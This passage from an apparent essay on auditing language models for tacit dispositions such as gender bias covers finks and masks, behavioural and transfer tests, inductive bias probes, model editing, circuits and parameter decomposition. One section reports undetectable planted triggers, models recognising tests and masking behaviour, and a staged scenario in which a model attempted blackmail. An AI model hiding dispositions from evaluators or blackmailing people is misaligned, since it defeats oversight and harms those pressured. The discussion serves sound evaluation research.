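If this analysis is right, a tester can in principle check for the disposition by bringing about S and watching for R. But Schrenk (2010), in *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism*, credits C. B. Martin with showing, through cases he described in 1994, that the conditional is neither sufficient nor necessary for the disposition.

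In *Finkish Dispositions*, the philosopher David Lewis imagines a sorcerer who is fond of a fragile glass and would harden it by magic the instant anything struck it. The glass is fragile, but it would not break if struck. A *fink* is something that, like the sorcerer, would remove a disposition as soon as its trigger occurred. A fink can also do the reverse, as when a sorcerer would make a tough glass brittle the instant anything struck it.

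A *mask* prevents a disposition from showing without removing it. *Teleological Dispositions* discusses the example of a poison whose victim takes an antidote in time. The poison is still disposed to kill, although this victim survives.

Lewis repaired the analysis by holding the object's internal make-up fixed. Roughly, a glass is fragile if it has some intrinsic property such that, if something struck it and it kept that property long enough, the striking and the property would together cause it to break. Schlosser, in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, points out that this handles finks but not masks, since a masked poison keeps its chemistry throughout and still fails to kill. A few philosophers defend the simple analysis, but Gebharter (2021), in *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions*, finds that no conditional account yet handles all the counterexamples.

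An inspector needs to know whether a fink or a mask is affecting a test, but doesn't need a perfect analysis of dispositions. A model's weights normally stay the same while it answers, so a question can't remove a disposition that lies in them, but the question stays in the conversation and affects what follows. If the inspector asks whether doctors are usually men and then requests a story about a doctor, the first question may suppress the model's tendency to make doctors men for the rest of the conversation. A question can also create a commitment, as happened when Shkolnikov asked models about a secret choice they had never made. The inspector can avoid both problems by starting every test with a fresh conversation and the same weights, which is a practical version of Lewis's repair. Psychologists can't do the same, because they can't return a person to their state before the experiment.

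Masks are harder to deal with, because a fresh copy of the model may have the same mask. For example, an instruction to call every character "they" would prevent a test that counts pronouns from detecting a presumption about doctors' gender. The presumption could still affect which characters give orders and which take notes. The inspector has to remove the mask or, as implicit association tests try to do, find a task that it doesn't cover.

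### Testing across contexts

In their May 2026 draft, *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede argue that researchers should begin with behaviour in many contexts. They criticise finding an internal state and then checking it against a list of the features of belief, such as Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards, mainly because states other than beliefs could meet the same standards.

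Friedman and Duede's example is *acceptance*, a notion from the philosopher Michael Bratman. To accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A barrister who privately doubts her client's innocence may still accept it throughout a trial and plan every question accordingly. Acceptances guide behaviour, have to be consistent with one another to some degree and can concern any subject, so a truth probe might respond to them as it does to beliefs. According to Friedman and Duede, beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas acceptances vary with the practical stakes. A tester therefore has to vary both the evidence and the stakes to tell them apart.

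Suppose a model makes every unnamed doctor in its stories a man. The inspector could ask it to plan changing rooms for a hospital's doctors, where a wrong guess would be expensive. If the model plans equally for men and women, it may have accepted the assumption that doctors are men only for fiction. If it plans mostly for men but revises the plan after reading the hospital's staff figures, the assumption looks more like a belief. If it keeps the plan after reading the figures, it would be closer to Wright's rat, whose aversion to a poison doesn't combine with anything else it knows.

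Friedman and Duede list four things that testers can vary: the model's training and standing instructions, the kind of prompt, the tools available and the conversation so far. They describe a 2025 study in which Geng and colleagues asked models for their opinions, for instance on banning single-use plastics, and then gave them a related choice, such as disposable or reusable cutlery. Both the stated opinions and the choices shifted after the models debated the issue or read about it. Testers who use only new conversations would miss these shifts.

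Behaviour can also show researchers what to look for inside a model. Friedman and Duede borrow an example from neuroscience about fish that sense their surroundings with weak electric fields. Researchers had studied the fish using signals that covered the whole body. By watching the fish hunt, they learned that such signals were mostly communication and that prey produced much narrower ones. They then tried narrow signals and found a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

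The tests should also be *severe*, meaning that a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail them. If a model with no presumption made doctors men half the time, the chance of ten male doctors in ten stories would be 1 in 1,024. Ten out of ten is therefore a severe test of whether the pattern is due to chance, but a weak one of whether the model presumes in general that doctors are men, because a model that merely follows the conventions of thrillers could produce the same result if all ten stories were thrillers.

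The argument about acceptance is strong against a probe used in a single context, but researchers could run the same probe while varying the stakes and check whether its readings change with them. Friedman and Duede reply that designing data for this would be a research task in itself, but so is designing good behavioural tests. Their case supports varying the context more than it supports preferring behaviour to internal states. In practice, behavioural tools can be more productive, as they were in AuditBench.

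### The same behaviour from a different process

The best defence of internal methods is that different processes can produce the same behaviour. In *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, Grzankowski (2024) makes this argument against a Microsoft study that used tests inspired by psychology to argue that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of general intelligence. When a child passes such a test, people can infer what kind of process produced the answer because they know that children's brains resemble adults', but they have no comparable knowledge about a language model.

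Grzankowski uses a thought experiment by Ned Block, who imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. It works like network C, the classifier that memorised its answers, but on an enormous scale. No conversation within that length could distinguish the machine from a speaker who works out what to say.

A machine that stores a reply for every possible conversation is logically possible, but nobody could build it. If there were only 1,000 sensible remarks at each turn, 30 turns would allow 10⁹⁰ conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real model has far too few weights to store them all, so if it handles a wide range of new cases correctly, it must be reusing machinery across them. This inference relies on an internal fact, the model's size, as well as on its behaviour, and it doesn't identify the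 reused machinery.

Behaviour can sometimes identify the process more closely. Clever Hans was a horse who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. Investigators varied who asked the questions and whether Hans could see the questioner, and found that he succeeded when the questioner knew the answer. He was responding to the questioner's unintentional cues. Grzankowski acknowledges that the investigators discovered this by observing more behaviour. They were able to because they chose a variation in which arithmetic and cue-reading would produce different results.

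### The transfer test

Research on perception offers a systematic way to choose such variations. In *Bayesian decision theory*, an ideal decision combines a prior (how probable each possibility was beforehand), the new evidence, and the stakes (how good or bad each outcome would be). People often come close to this ideal in simple visual tasks. Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, argue that this is weak evidence that the brain performs the calculation, because a very different process could produce nearly the same results. They propose testing *transfer* instead. If a system keeps the prior, evidence and stakes separate, it can combine a familiar prior with new evidence or new stakes without practising the combination.

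The clinic from earlier shows how this works. Let p be the share of patients who are ill. Referring a patient is worthwhile when

likelihood ratio > (cost of a needless referral / cost of a missed illness) × (1 − p)/p

The table gives the threshold for referral in four situations.

| | 1% of patients are ill | 10% of patients are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Both mistakes cost the same | 99 | 9 |
| A missed illness costs four times as much | 24.75 | 2.25 |

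Suppose a trainee has practised in every situation except the one at the bottom right. A trainee who keeps the base rate and the costs separate can work out the threshold for that situation, 2.25, on the first day, but one who has learned a separate threshold for each situation has to learn it from scratch.

When the note gives a new base rate of 10%, network A immediately lowers its threshold from 99 to 9. Networks B and C don't change until somebody retrains them. Testing with new evidence distinguishes B from C. Given a likelihood ratio of 75 at a 1% base rate, A and B both correctly answer 43%, while C has no basis for an answer. Changing the stakes would not distinguish any of the three, because they only report probabilities and the clinic can choose its own cutoff. It is useful for testing systems that make the decision themselves.

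A pass is good evidence only if the system has never encountered the combination before, which is hard to establish for a language model trained on much of the internet. A failure is also ambiguous. For example, A might keep the base rate separate but fail because it could not read the handwriting on a note, which would be a mask. B applies its presumption through a single mechanism, but it fails when the base rate changes because no input can alter −4.6. The transfer test therefore detects explicit representations better than it detects tacit rules.

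Retraining can reveal B's mechanism. Suppose somebody retrains B and C at the new clinic, using only patients whose evidence has a likelihood ratio of 20. If this corrects B's −4.6, B will also answer correctly for a likelihood ratio of 50, which was not in the retraining data, whereas C's answer will change only for a ratio of 20.

### What a model learns from a few examples

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, developed a general test of this kind. They call it an *inductive bias probe*, though it doesn't read activations. A model's inductive bias is the kind of pattern it tends to learn when a few examples fit many patterns. The test has four steps:

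1. The researchers specify the states that the model should be tracking, such as the arrangement of discs in a game of Othello.
2. They give each state a label, 0 or 1, at random.
3. They fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 labelled examples.
4. They check how the copy labels new inputs, and repeat the process with 100 sets of random labels.

If the model organises its inputs by state, it should always give the same label to two sequences of moves that lead to the same board, and often give different labels to sequences that lead to different boards. The table gives scores for both properties, where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. In the "walk", a simple task, the model tracks a position among five places in a row. The comparison models had no training before step 3.

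| Transformer | Same state, same label | Different states, different labels |
|---|---|---|
| Walk, not trained beforehand | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Walk, trained beforehand | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Othello, not trained beforehand | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Othello, trained beforehand | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The trained Othello model's preferred move was legal 99.9% of the time, yet on this test it did no better than a model that had never seen a game. Vafa and colleagues found that it tended to group boards by their legal next moves. It scored 0.46 at telling apart different boards that allowed the same moves, and 0.63 when the boards allowed different moves. Training required the model only to predict legal moves, and grouping boards this way is enough for that.

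Earlier probing had found that a similar network's activations encoded the whole board. Both results can be true, because a network may encode the board without using that information when it learns something new. The inductive bias probe also doesn't require choosing between "black" and "mine" as labels, since it depends only on whether two games reach the same state.

The researchers also trained a transformer on planetary orbits in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted positions almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all wrong. Three of them depended on only one mass and did not depend on distance, whereas in Newton's law the force depends on both masses and the distance between them. The same search recovered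 Newton's law every time from the predictions of a simple method that was given the true masses and positions. The orbit model seems to have learned many local habits that together produced good predictions, which is closer to mere conformity than to a tacit law of gravity.

These results have limits. Training on Othello still helped the transformer learn new tasks that depended on the board. For example, its accuracy at judging which colour had more discs rose from 75% to 96%. The scores also change with the number of examples in step 3. Fine-tuning alters the weights, so it can act as a fink, removing or creating the disposition under test. Three commercial language models also did poorly in a separate experiment that gave them a few force values in the prompt, but it covered only five solar systems, and newer models have since replaced all three.

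Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that the tester has to specify the states in advance. A tester with a specific suspicion can do that. For example, a tester who suspects that a model assumes doctors are men could fine-tune it to write "blue" after sentences about men and "green" after sentences about women, leaving out any sentences about doctors. If the model then wrote "blue" after "The doctor closed the file", it would be treating the doctor as a man, even though nobody had asked it about doctors or gender. The tester would still need to check that "blue" was not the model's default for unclear cases.

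### What an agent's choices reveal

The orbit model was excellent at its task without having learned the law behind it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the meaning of "world model" varies. Vafa and colleagues use the term for a set of states and a way of assigning inputs to them, while Richens and colleagues use it for something that predicts the result of each action.

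They assume an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent can see the current state, and the probability P that an action leads from one state to another never changes. Goals can have several steps. The agent is competent at goals of up to *n* steps, meaning that its chance of achieving any such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. The agent also always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

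In the proof, a tester offers the agent a series of choices. Suppose a robot's attempts to open a stiff gate succeed 30% of the time. The tester gives it 100 attempts and a choice of two goals: open the gate at most r times, or open it more than r times. A perfect agent chooses "more than" when r is 10 and "at most" when r is 50. It switches at r = 30, the median number of successes. The tester can estimate the probability of success from the point at which the robot switches, without asking the robot for it.

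For an imperfect agent, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and the agent always does as well as the best possible agent, the error is at most 0.1 for goals of 51 steps and 0.05 for goals of 201 steps. If the agent has only half the best possible chance of success, the error at 51 steps is at most 0.14. For rare events, the guarantee is much weaker relative to P. If P is 0.001, the error at 51 steps could be about 0.006, or six times P, so an agent can be very capable without having learned much about rare events.

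A second theorem shows that if an agent pursues only immediate results, its choices put no useful limits on these probabilities, even if the agent is perfect. Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the assumption about competence, but the average error was still low, and it fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to less general agents and to environments that the agent can't fully observe.

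The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain the information needed to predict its environment. Richens and colleagues say that it doesn't show whether the agent uses that information to plan. The information also doesn't have to be in one place. A machine that had memorised the right choice for every goal would meet the theorem's conditions too, so meeting them doesn't establish whether an agent resembles A, B or C. The method can also miss things the agent has learned. An agent that understood its environment but planned badly could fail the competence condition, and probing might still find what it had learned.

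A further difficulty is that the proof recovers the real environment, whereas a bias is often a mistaken assumption about it. Richens and colleagues also consider an agent that is competent by the standards of its own model of the world, and the same procedure then recovers that model. An inspector might apply this by asking an AI model to bet on whether more than r of the next 100 doctors it meets will be women, for different values of r. The value at which the model switches its bet would indicate how many it assumes will be women. But this works only if the model acts on one consistent picture of the world. A model that rejects a stereotype when asked about it but follows it in stories might bet sensibly and still write every doctor as a man.

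### Rare triggers and recognised tests

An inspector can run only finitely many tests, and Quine's and Kripke's arguments show that many rules will fit the results, however well the tests are chosen. The inspector can still use statistics to put an upper limit on how often a model is likely to misbehave on prompts like those in the tests. If it misbehaves on a share p of such prompts, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in N random tests is (1 − p)^N, which is about 5% when p is 3/N. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the inspector can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.1%. A model that answers a million similar prompts a day could still misbehave almost 1,000 times a day. The calculation gives no guarantee about prompts of a different kind. Friedman and Duede accept that results from one context may not hold in another, and they regard the resulting slow progress as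 appropriate caution.

Random tests are very unlikely to reveal a disposition with a rare trigger. Suppose a model misbehaves only after one particular sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are about 6 × 10¹⁸ such sequences, and trying them all at a million per second would take roughly 200,000 years. An inspector with some idea of the trigger can do far better. However, researchers have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a developer can plant some behaviours that no feasible amount of testing would detect.

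A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested, which Friedman and Duede raise as a problem for behavioural analysis. Such recognition masks the disposition, which remains in the weights but isn't displayed because the model assumes the situation is a test. Using fresh copies or repeating the test doesn't help, because each copy can recognise the test each time. In Anthropic's staged blackmail scenario, the model attempted blackmail only after the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake" from its activations.

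## What tests on circuits and weights can establish

Anthropic found the model's readiness to blackmail by removing something from its activations and seeing what changed. On the *interventionist* account of causation, X directly causes Y if some change to X would change Y while everything else in the system stayed the same. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, favour experiments of this kind because a model's inputs and outputs don't show how it gets from one to the other.

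Budding thinks we can also use interventions to answer Quine's question about which of two sets of rules guides a system when both fit its behaviour equally well. Altering a tacit rule should change the system's answers in every case the rule covers, whereas altering one memorised answer should change only that answer. This test works in clear cases, but some interventions change just as many answers in a network that has memorised everything.

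### The common-factor test

An inspector can test directly for the shared cause that Evans and Davies required. Suppose the suspected rule is that a model makes a doctor a man unless the text says otherwise:

1. Collect covered cases, such as 100 varied scenes with a doctor whose sex the text leaves open. They should not include any scenes that helped to find the component under test.
2. Write matched controls. In some, the text states the doctor's sex, and in others the character has a different job.
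3. Disable or alter the candidate component.
4. Count the answers that change in each group, leaving out any that are merely garbled.
5. Do the same with random components of equal size.

Suppose that disabling the component changes the model's behaviour in 94 of the 100 covered cases and 3 of 100 controls, while disabling a random component changes it in about 3 cases in each group. The 94 cases then share a cause that the controls lack. If the network had memorised each case separately, disabling the component might change its behaviour in only 2 of the 100 covered cases.

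Disabling a component can also have a wide effect when the component has little to do with the rule. If it detects the word "doctor", disabling it could change most of the covered scenes even in a model that had memorised them one by one, much as a single blockage could wipe out a whole row of Davies's memory cells. Questions about where doctors work and what they wear can serve as controls. If the model also gets these wrong, the component probably carries the topic rather than the presumption.

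A narrow effect can mislead too. Budding notes that neural networks are often redundant, with several layers doing similar work, so another copy of the mechanism may take over when the inspector disables the first. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) points out that components can also cancel each other out. If one component raises a score by 3 and another lowers it by 3, removing either one alone changes the score, but removing both does not. The inspector therefore has to test combinations of components, and even ten components have 1,023 possible combinations.

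### Removing a rule and inserting one

Network B adds −4.6 to the log-odds for every patient at the clinic, so no patients can serve as controls, but the inspector can predict exactly what an intervention should do. Setting −4.6 to zero raises B's prior probability of illness to 50%. Its answer for a likelihood ratio of 20 should rise from 17% to 95%, and the log-odds for every other patient should also rise by 4.6.

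Researchers often disable a component by replacing its output with its average over many inputs. That would fail here because the output is −4.6 for every patient, so the average is also −4.6. An inspector who used this method would see no effect and could wrongly conclude that the component did nothing.

Inserting a correction can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose network C, which has memorised its four answers, stores them as log-odds and passes them through a final step that adds 0. Changing that 0 to 2.4 corrects all four answers for a clinic where 10% of patients are ill, just as changing −4.6 to −2.2 corrects all of B's. Someone who saw only the corrections might think that each network had a single presumption about the base rate. Setting the original term to zero distinguishes them, because it changes all of B's answers and none of C's.

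An insertion shows that all the cases pass through a certain point, but the network's original answers may not have had a common source there.

### Editing a stored fact

This distinction matters for the best-known experiments on changing what a model knows. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues looked for where a language model stores facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Using a method called *causal tracing*, which Budding describes, they corrupted the model's activations until it stopped giving the right answer, then restored them piece by piece to find which ones brought the answer back. Activations in the middle-layer modules that process each word separately mattered most.

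Meng and colleagues treated each of these modules as a memory that receives a *key*, such as the activations for "Space Needle", and returns a *value* containing properties of the Space Needle. To change a fact, they changed the module's weights so that the old key returned a new value. In simplified form, with W for the weights, k for the key and v* for the new value, the edit is

W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (k·k)

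The edited module returns exactly v* for the key k. For another key k₂, its output changes by (k·k₂)/(k·k) times the change for k. If k is (1, 0), the output for a paraphrase with the key (0.9, 0.1) changes by 90% as much, and the output for an unrelated subject with the key (0, 1) doesn't change.

The researchers measured *generalisation*, whether the edit also changed answers to paraphrases, and *specificity*, whether it left unrelated answers alone. Both were high, though not perfect. Budding concludes that the module works as a kind of causal common factor, but the edit inserted a new value. Prompts about the Eiffel Tower produce similar keys because they mention the same tower, and a strong new value at that point could override the old answer whether it came from one mechanism or several. The result is good evidence that the prompts share a property that can route them through the same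 part of the model, but weaker evidence that they already shared a source for "Paris".

A year later, Peter Hase and colleagues found that edits in other places worked about as well, and that the location causal tracing identified for a fact did not predict where editing it would work best. This may be because tracing finds activations that carry the answer, while an edit can succeed wherever new information will reach the output. Slocum and colleagues found that the edited beliefs also tend to be shallow. An inspector who removes a bias by editing a model therefore may not have found its cause.

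### Whether cases change together in training

An inspector who can retrain the model can also adapt Evans's tests of learning and forgetting by checking whether the cases the disposition would cover improve, fail and recover together.

For example, the inspector could fine-tune a copy of the model on ten scenes in which the doctor is a woman, then check the other 90. If the default changes throughout, the inspector could disable the suspected component and see whether the change disappears everywhere. Retraining the damaged copy on the same ten scenes would then show whether the other 90 recover as well. None of these results is decisive on its own, since training can alter separate mechanisms at the same time. A component is a much stronger candidate if it passes the common-factor test and the cases it covers also recover together.

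Networks sometimes move from memorised answers to a general rule during training. In *grokking*, a network learns its training examples, makes little visible progress on new ones for a long time, and then quickly becomes good at them. Its internal complexity typically falls as it improves on new examples, which fits the idea that a compact mechanism is replacing many memorised cases.

A mechanism can start to form well before a model's performance suddenly improves. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a small transformer that learned addition with remainders, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. Its general mechanism developed gradually before the jump in performance, while the model still relied mainly on memorised answers. A behavioural test during that period would have suggested that the model merely conformed to the rule, although the tacit rule was already partly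 in place.

### A default tendency to decline

A *circuit* is a set of connected parts of a model that produces a behaviour. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. They trained a substitute for parts of the model, made of features that are easier to interpret, and used it to map how features influenced one another on particular prompts. They then checked the map by changing activations in the original model.

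Researchers found features associated with declining to answer that were active by default when a user asked the assistant something. Features for familiar people and subjects suppressed these default features. Michael Jordan's name activated the features for familiar people, so the model could answer that he played basketball, but it declined to name a sport for Michael Batkin, whose name was unfamiliar. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

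This tendency is a disposition that works partly through explicit representations. The features for declining and for familiar subjects are explicit representations because they vary with the question and later processing uses them. But the general policy of declining unless the subject is familiar doesn't need its own feature. The connections between those features can implement it, much as the Sokoban agent's weights extend the paths that its activations represent. An inspector could use a probe to detect that the model was about to decline without discovering the policy.

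A full common-factor test would count the effects across many covered cases and controls, which the examples about Jordan and Batkin do not do. Javier Ferrando and colleagues had already found broader evidence in Google's Gemma 2 models in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). Some features distinguished familiar from unfamiliar names across films, cities, songs and sports players. Steering with these features could make a model refuse to answer questions about familiar names or invent facts about unfamiliar ones. That range of subjects makes it more plausible that the model has a shared mechanism for recognising what it knows.

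### Arithmetic from many narrow rules

A behaviour that extends to new cases may come from several mechanisms rather than one. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, traced much of how Llama 3 8B and several other models do simple sums to a small share of their neurons. Many of these neurons followed narrow rules of thumb, such as responding when the answer fell in a certain range. No single rule was enough to solve a problem, but together the rules usually favoured the right answer. For example, a rule that favours answers from 90 to 99 and another that favours answers ending in 5 would together select 95.

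Later work found more structure in how models add. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, Lindsey and colleagues found one path that estimated the size of the answer and another that worked out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. Features for the last digit were also active in other settings, such as predicting a number in a table, which suggests that the model had not simply memorised sums. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025) reported that three other models represent numbers on a spiral and add them by combining rotations. Some of the narrow rules may therefore use a shared representation of numbers. Beckmann and Queloz argue more generally that language models use crude heuristics alongside more sophisticated mechanisms.

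The common-factor test can give different results for the same component, depending on whether it is applied to a narrow rule or to addition as a whole. Of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, 100 have a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9. If one mechanism supplies the last digit for those 100 sums and no others, the model has a tacit rule that such sums end in 5. But that mechanism covers only 1% of the sums, so for addition as a whole the result would look more like mere conformity, although the model could still solve sums it had never seen.

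A presumption about doctors could also be a collection of habits, perhaps one for thrillers and another for reference letters. No single component would then pass the test for the whole presumption. The bias could still appear in new thrillers and letters, and removing it might take several repairs.

### Splitting weights into mechanisms

A common-factor test needs a candidate component. Neurons and attention heads are convenient candidates, but one mechanism may be spread over many of them, and each may take part in several mechanisms. *Parameter decomposition* is a way to find better candidates by splitting a network's weights into pieces, whereas a sparse autoencoder splits its activations.

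In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) set three requirements for splitting a network's weights into pieces. The pieces must add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input, and each piece should be as simple as possible. For example, the knowledge that the sky is blue might be spread over several layers, but removing the piece responsible for it should affect the network's output only when the network uses that knowledge.

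A small layer with three inputs and two activations shows how this works. The first input adds (1, 0) to the activations, the second adds (0, 1) and the third adds (−1, −1). The layer's weights are the sum of three pieces, one for each input. If only the third input is on, the layer outputs (−1, −1), and removing the other two pieces doesn't change the output. Standard methods such as singular value decomposition would find at most two pieces, because the layer has only two activations.

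Braun and colleagues tested their method on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One network compressed five inputs into two activations. The method recovered all five pieces with almost exactly the right directions (an average cosine similarity of 0.998), but they were about 11% too small. Another network computed 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. The method found a piece for each function, but some pieces also partly computed a second function. This happened more often when the functions spanned two layers.

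The original method was too expensive and too sensitive to its settings for larger networks, as Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, acknowledged when they proposed a successor. By April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues had applied a further version to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Each piece P in this version reads one direction in the activations and writes another. A second network estimates the importance g of each piece at each word, from 0 to 1. Training then tests the model with altered weights

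W′ = m₁P₁ + m₂P₂ + m₃P₃ + …

where each m can be anything from that piece's g up to 1. An essential piece, with g = 1, has to stay. A piece with g = 0 may be absent, partly present or fully present, and the model's output should stay the same in every case. Training penalises high importance values and changes in the output. To make the test demanding, it includes an adversarial search for the values of m that do the most harm.

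This requirement guards against mistaking a general mechanism for a memorised list. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an artificial decomposition with one piece for each training text, designed to reproduce the model's output on that text alone, and a leftover piece that makes the total equal the original weights. Such a look-up table could make even a network with general rules look like network C. The requirement excludes it because pieces that are unimportant for a text must not disrupt the model's output on that text, even when fully present, and these pieces would interfere with each other.

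The language model used about 10,000 pieces in total and needed an average of 205 of them at each word. When the researchers kept only the pieces they estimated to be important enough, the model predicted text only about as well as the original had after 8–12% of its training. A longer adversarial search also found combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces that drastically changed the output. The researchers argue that complete resistance to such searches may be the wrong aim, because an adversary can exploit faint interference between mechanisms. They don't know how much resistance is enough.

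Some individual pieces nevertheless had specific effects. After an opening angle bracket and two letters, the model gave the closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing one piece lowered this to 0.158, removing another instead lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The model then favoured other closing symbols, so the pieces seem to help select the right kind of bracket rather than detect that something needs closing. This test used a single prompt, so it doesn't show how many similar cases the pieces govern.

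### How far the decomposition of weights has scaled

Researchers have since made decomposition less demanding by decomposing only part of the network. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) describes a method that isolates only the pieces that process chosen inputs and leaves the rest of the network as one large piece. In a 12-block transformer, Vigouroux and Sharkey used it to remove and rewire memorised sequences with negligible effects on other inputs. We would expect such a narrow effect with memorised answers, since intervening on a tacit rule should affect every case the rule covers.

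*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) breaks into pieces all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small, along with single matrices from the larger Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. The method trains the pieces to reproduce the output of the matrix they come from, and links each piece to a feature in the activations. In Qwen, removing the pieces most relevant to a chosen feature had an effect 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as that of removing the same number at random. The ratio was 0.9 for the method of Bushnaq and colleagues.

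That is a useful version of the common-factor test's last step, but it measured effects on internal features rather than on a family of answers. Cao and colleagues also left out the training terms that encourage pieces to be independently removable, because these had mixed or negative effects in their experiments. Their method therefore lacks the safeguard against look-up tables. No one in this line of work has yet decomposed a whole model as large as those that companies offer to the public.

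Parameter decomposition is also unlikely to single out a background commitment such as B's −4.6, because it separates mechanisms by finding inputs that need one and not another, and B needs its −4.6 for every patient. Braun and colleagues put all of a network's *biases*, constants such as this one, into a single piece that is always active. In the LessWrong discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one commenter thought that circuits became much easier to separate once they were not active almost all the time. An inspector who already suspects the −4.6 can set it to zero and measure the effect.

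### Combining the two kinds of evidence

Behavioural and mechanistic tests can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. In the table below, a behaviour *generalises* if it extends to new cases that the rule covers, and *transfers* if it adjusts correctly when something relevant changes, such as the base rate. Behaviours rarely transfer without generalising, so the table has no separate row for that combination.

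A "readable state" is a state that a probe can read and that changes the covered answers when researchers alter it. A "shared component" passes the common-factor test, including the removal step, but no probe has found a readable state. A result of "neither" is informative only if the search was good enough to find a mechanism. An inspector can check this by training a known rule into a copy of the model and seeing whether the same search finds it.

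| Behaviour | Readable state | Shared component | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalises and transfers | Explicit representation, as in network A | Probably an explicit representation that the probe missed, since something has to carry the changed information | A real disposition with an unknown cause, unless the model had already practised the new combinations |
| Generalises but does not transfer | A representation with limited uses, or a mask that spoiled the transfer test | Tacit rule, as in network B | Several narrow mechanisms, or a single one that the search missed |
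| Does not generalise | A representation that governs fewer cases than the inspector suspected | A narrower rule, or a component that the cases share for some other reason | Mere conformity, as in network C |
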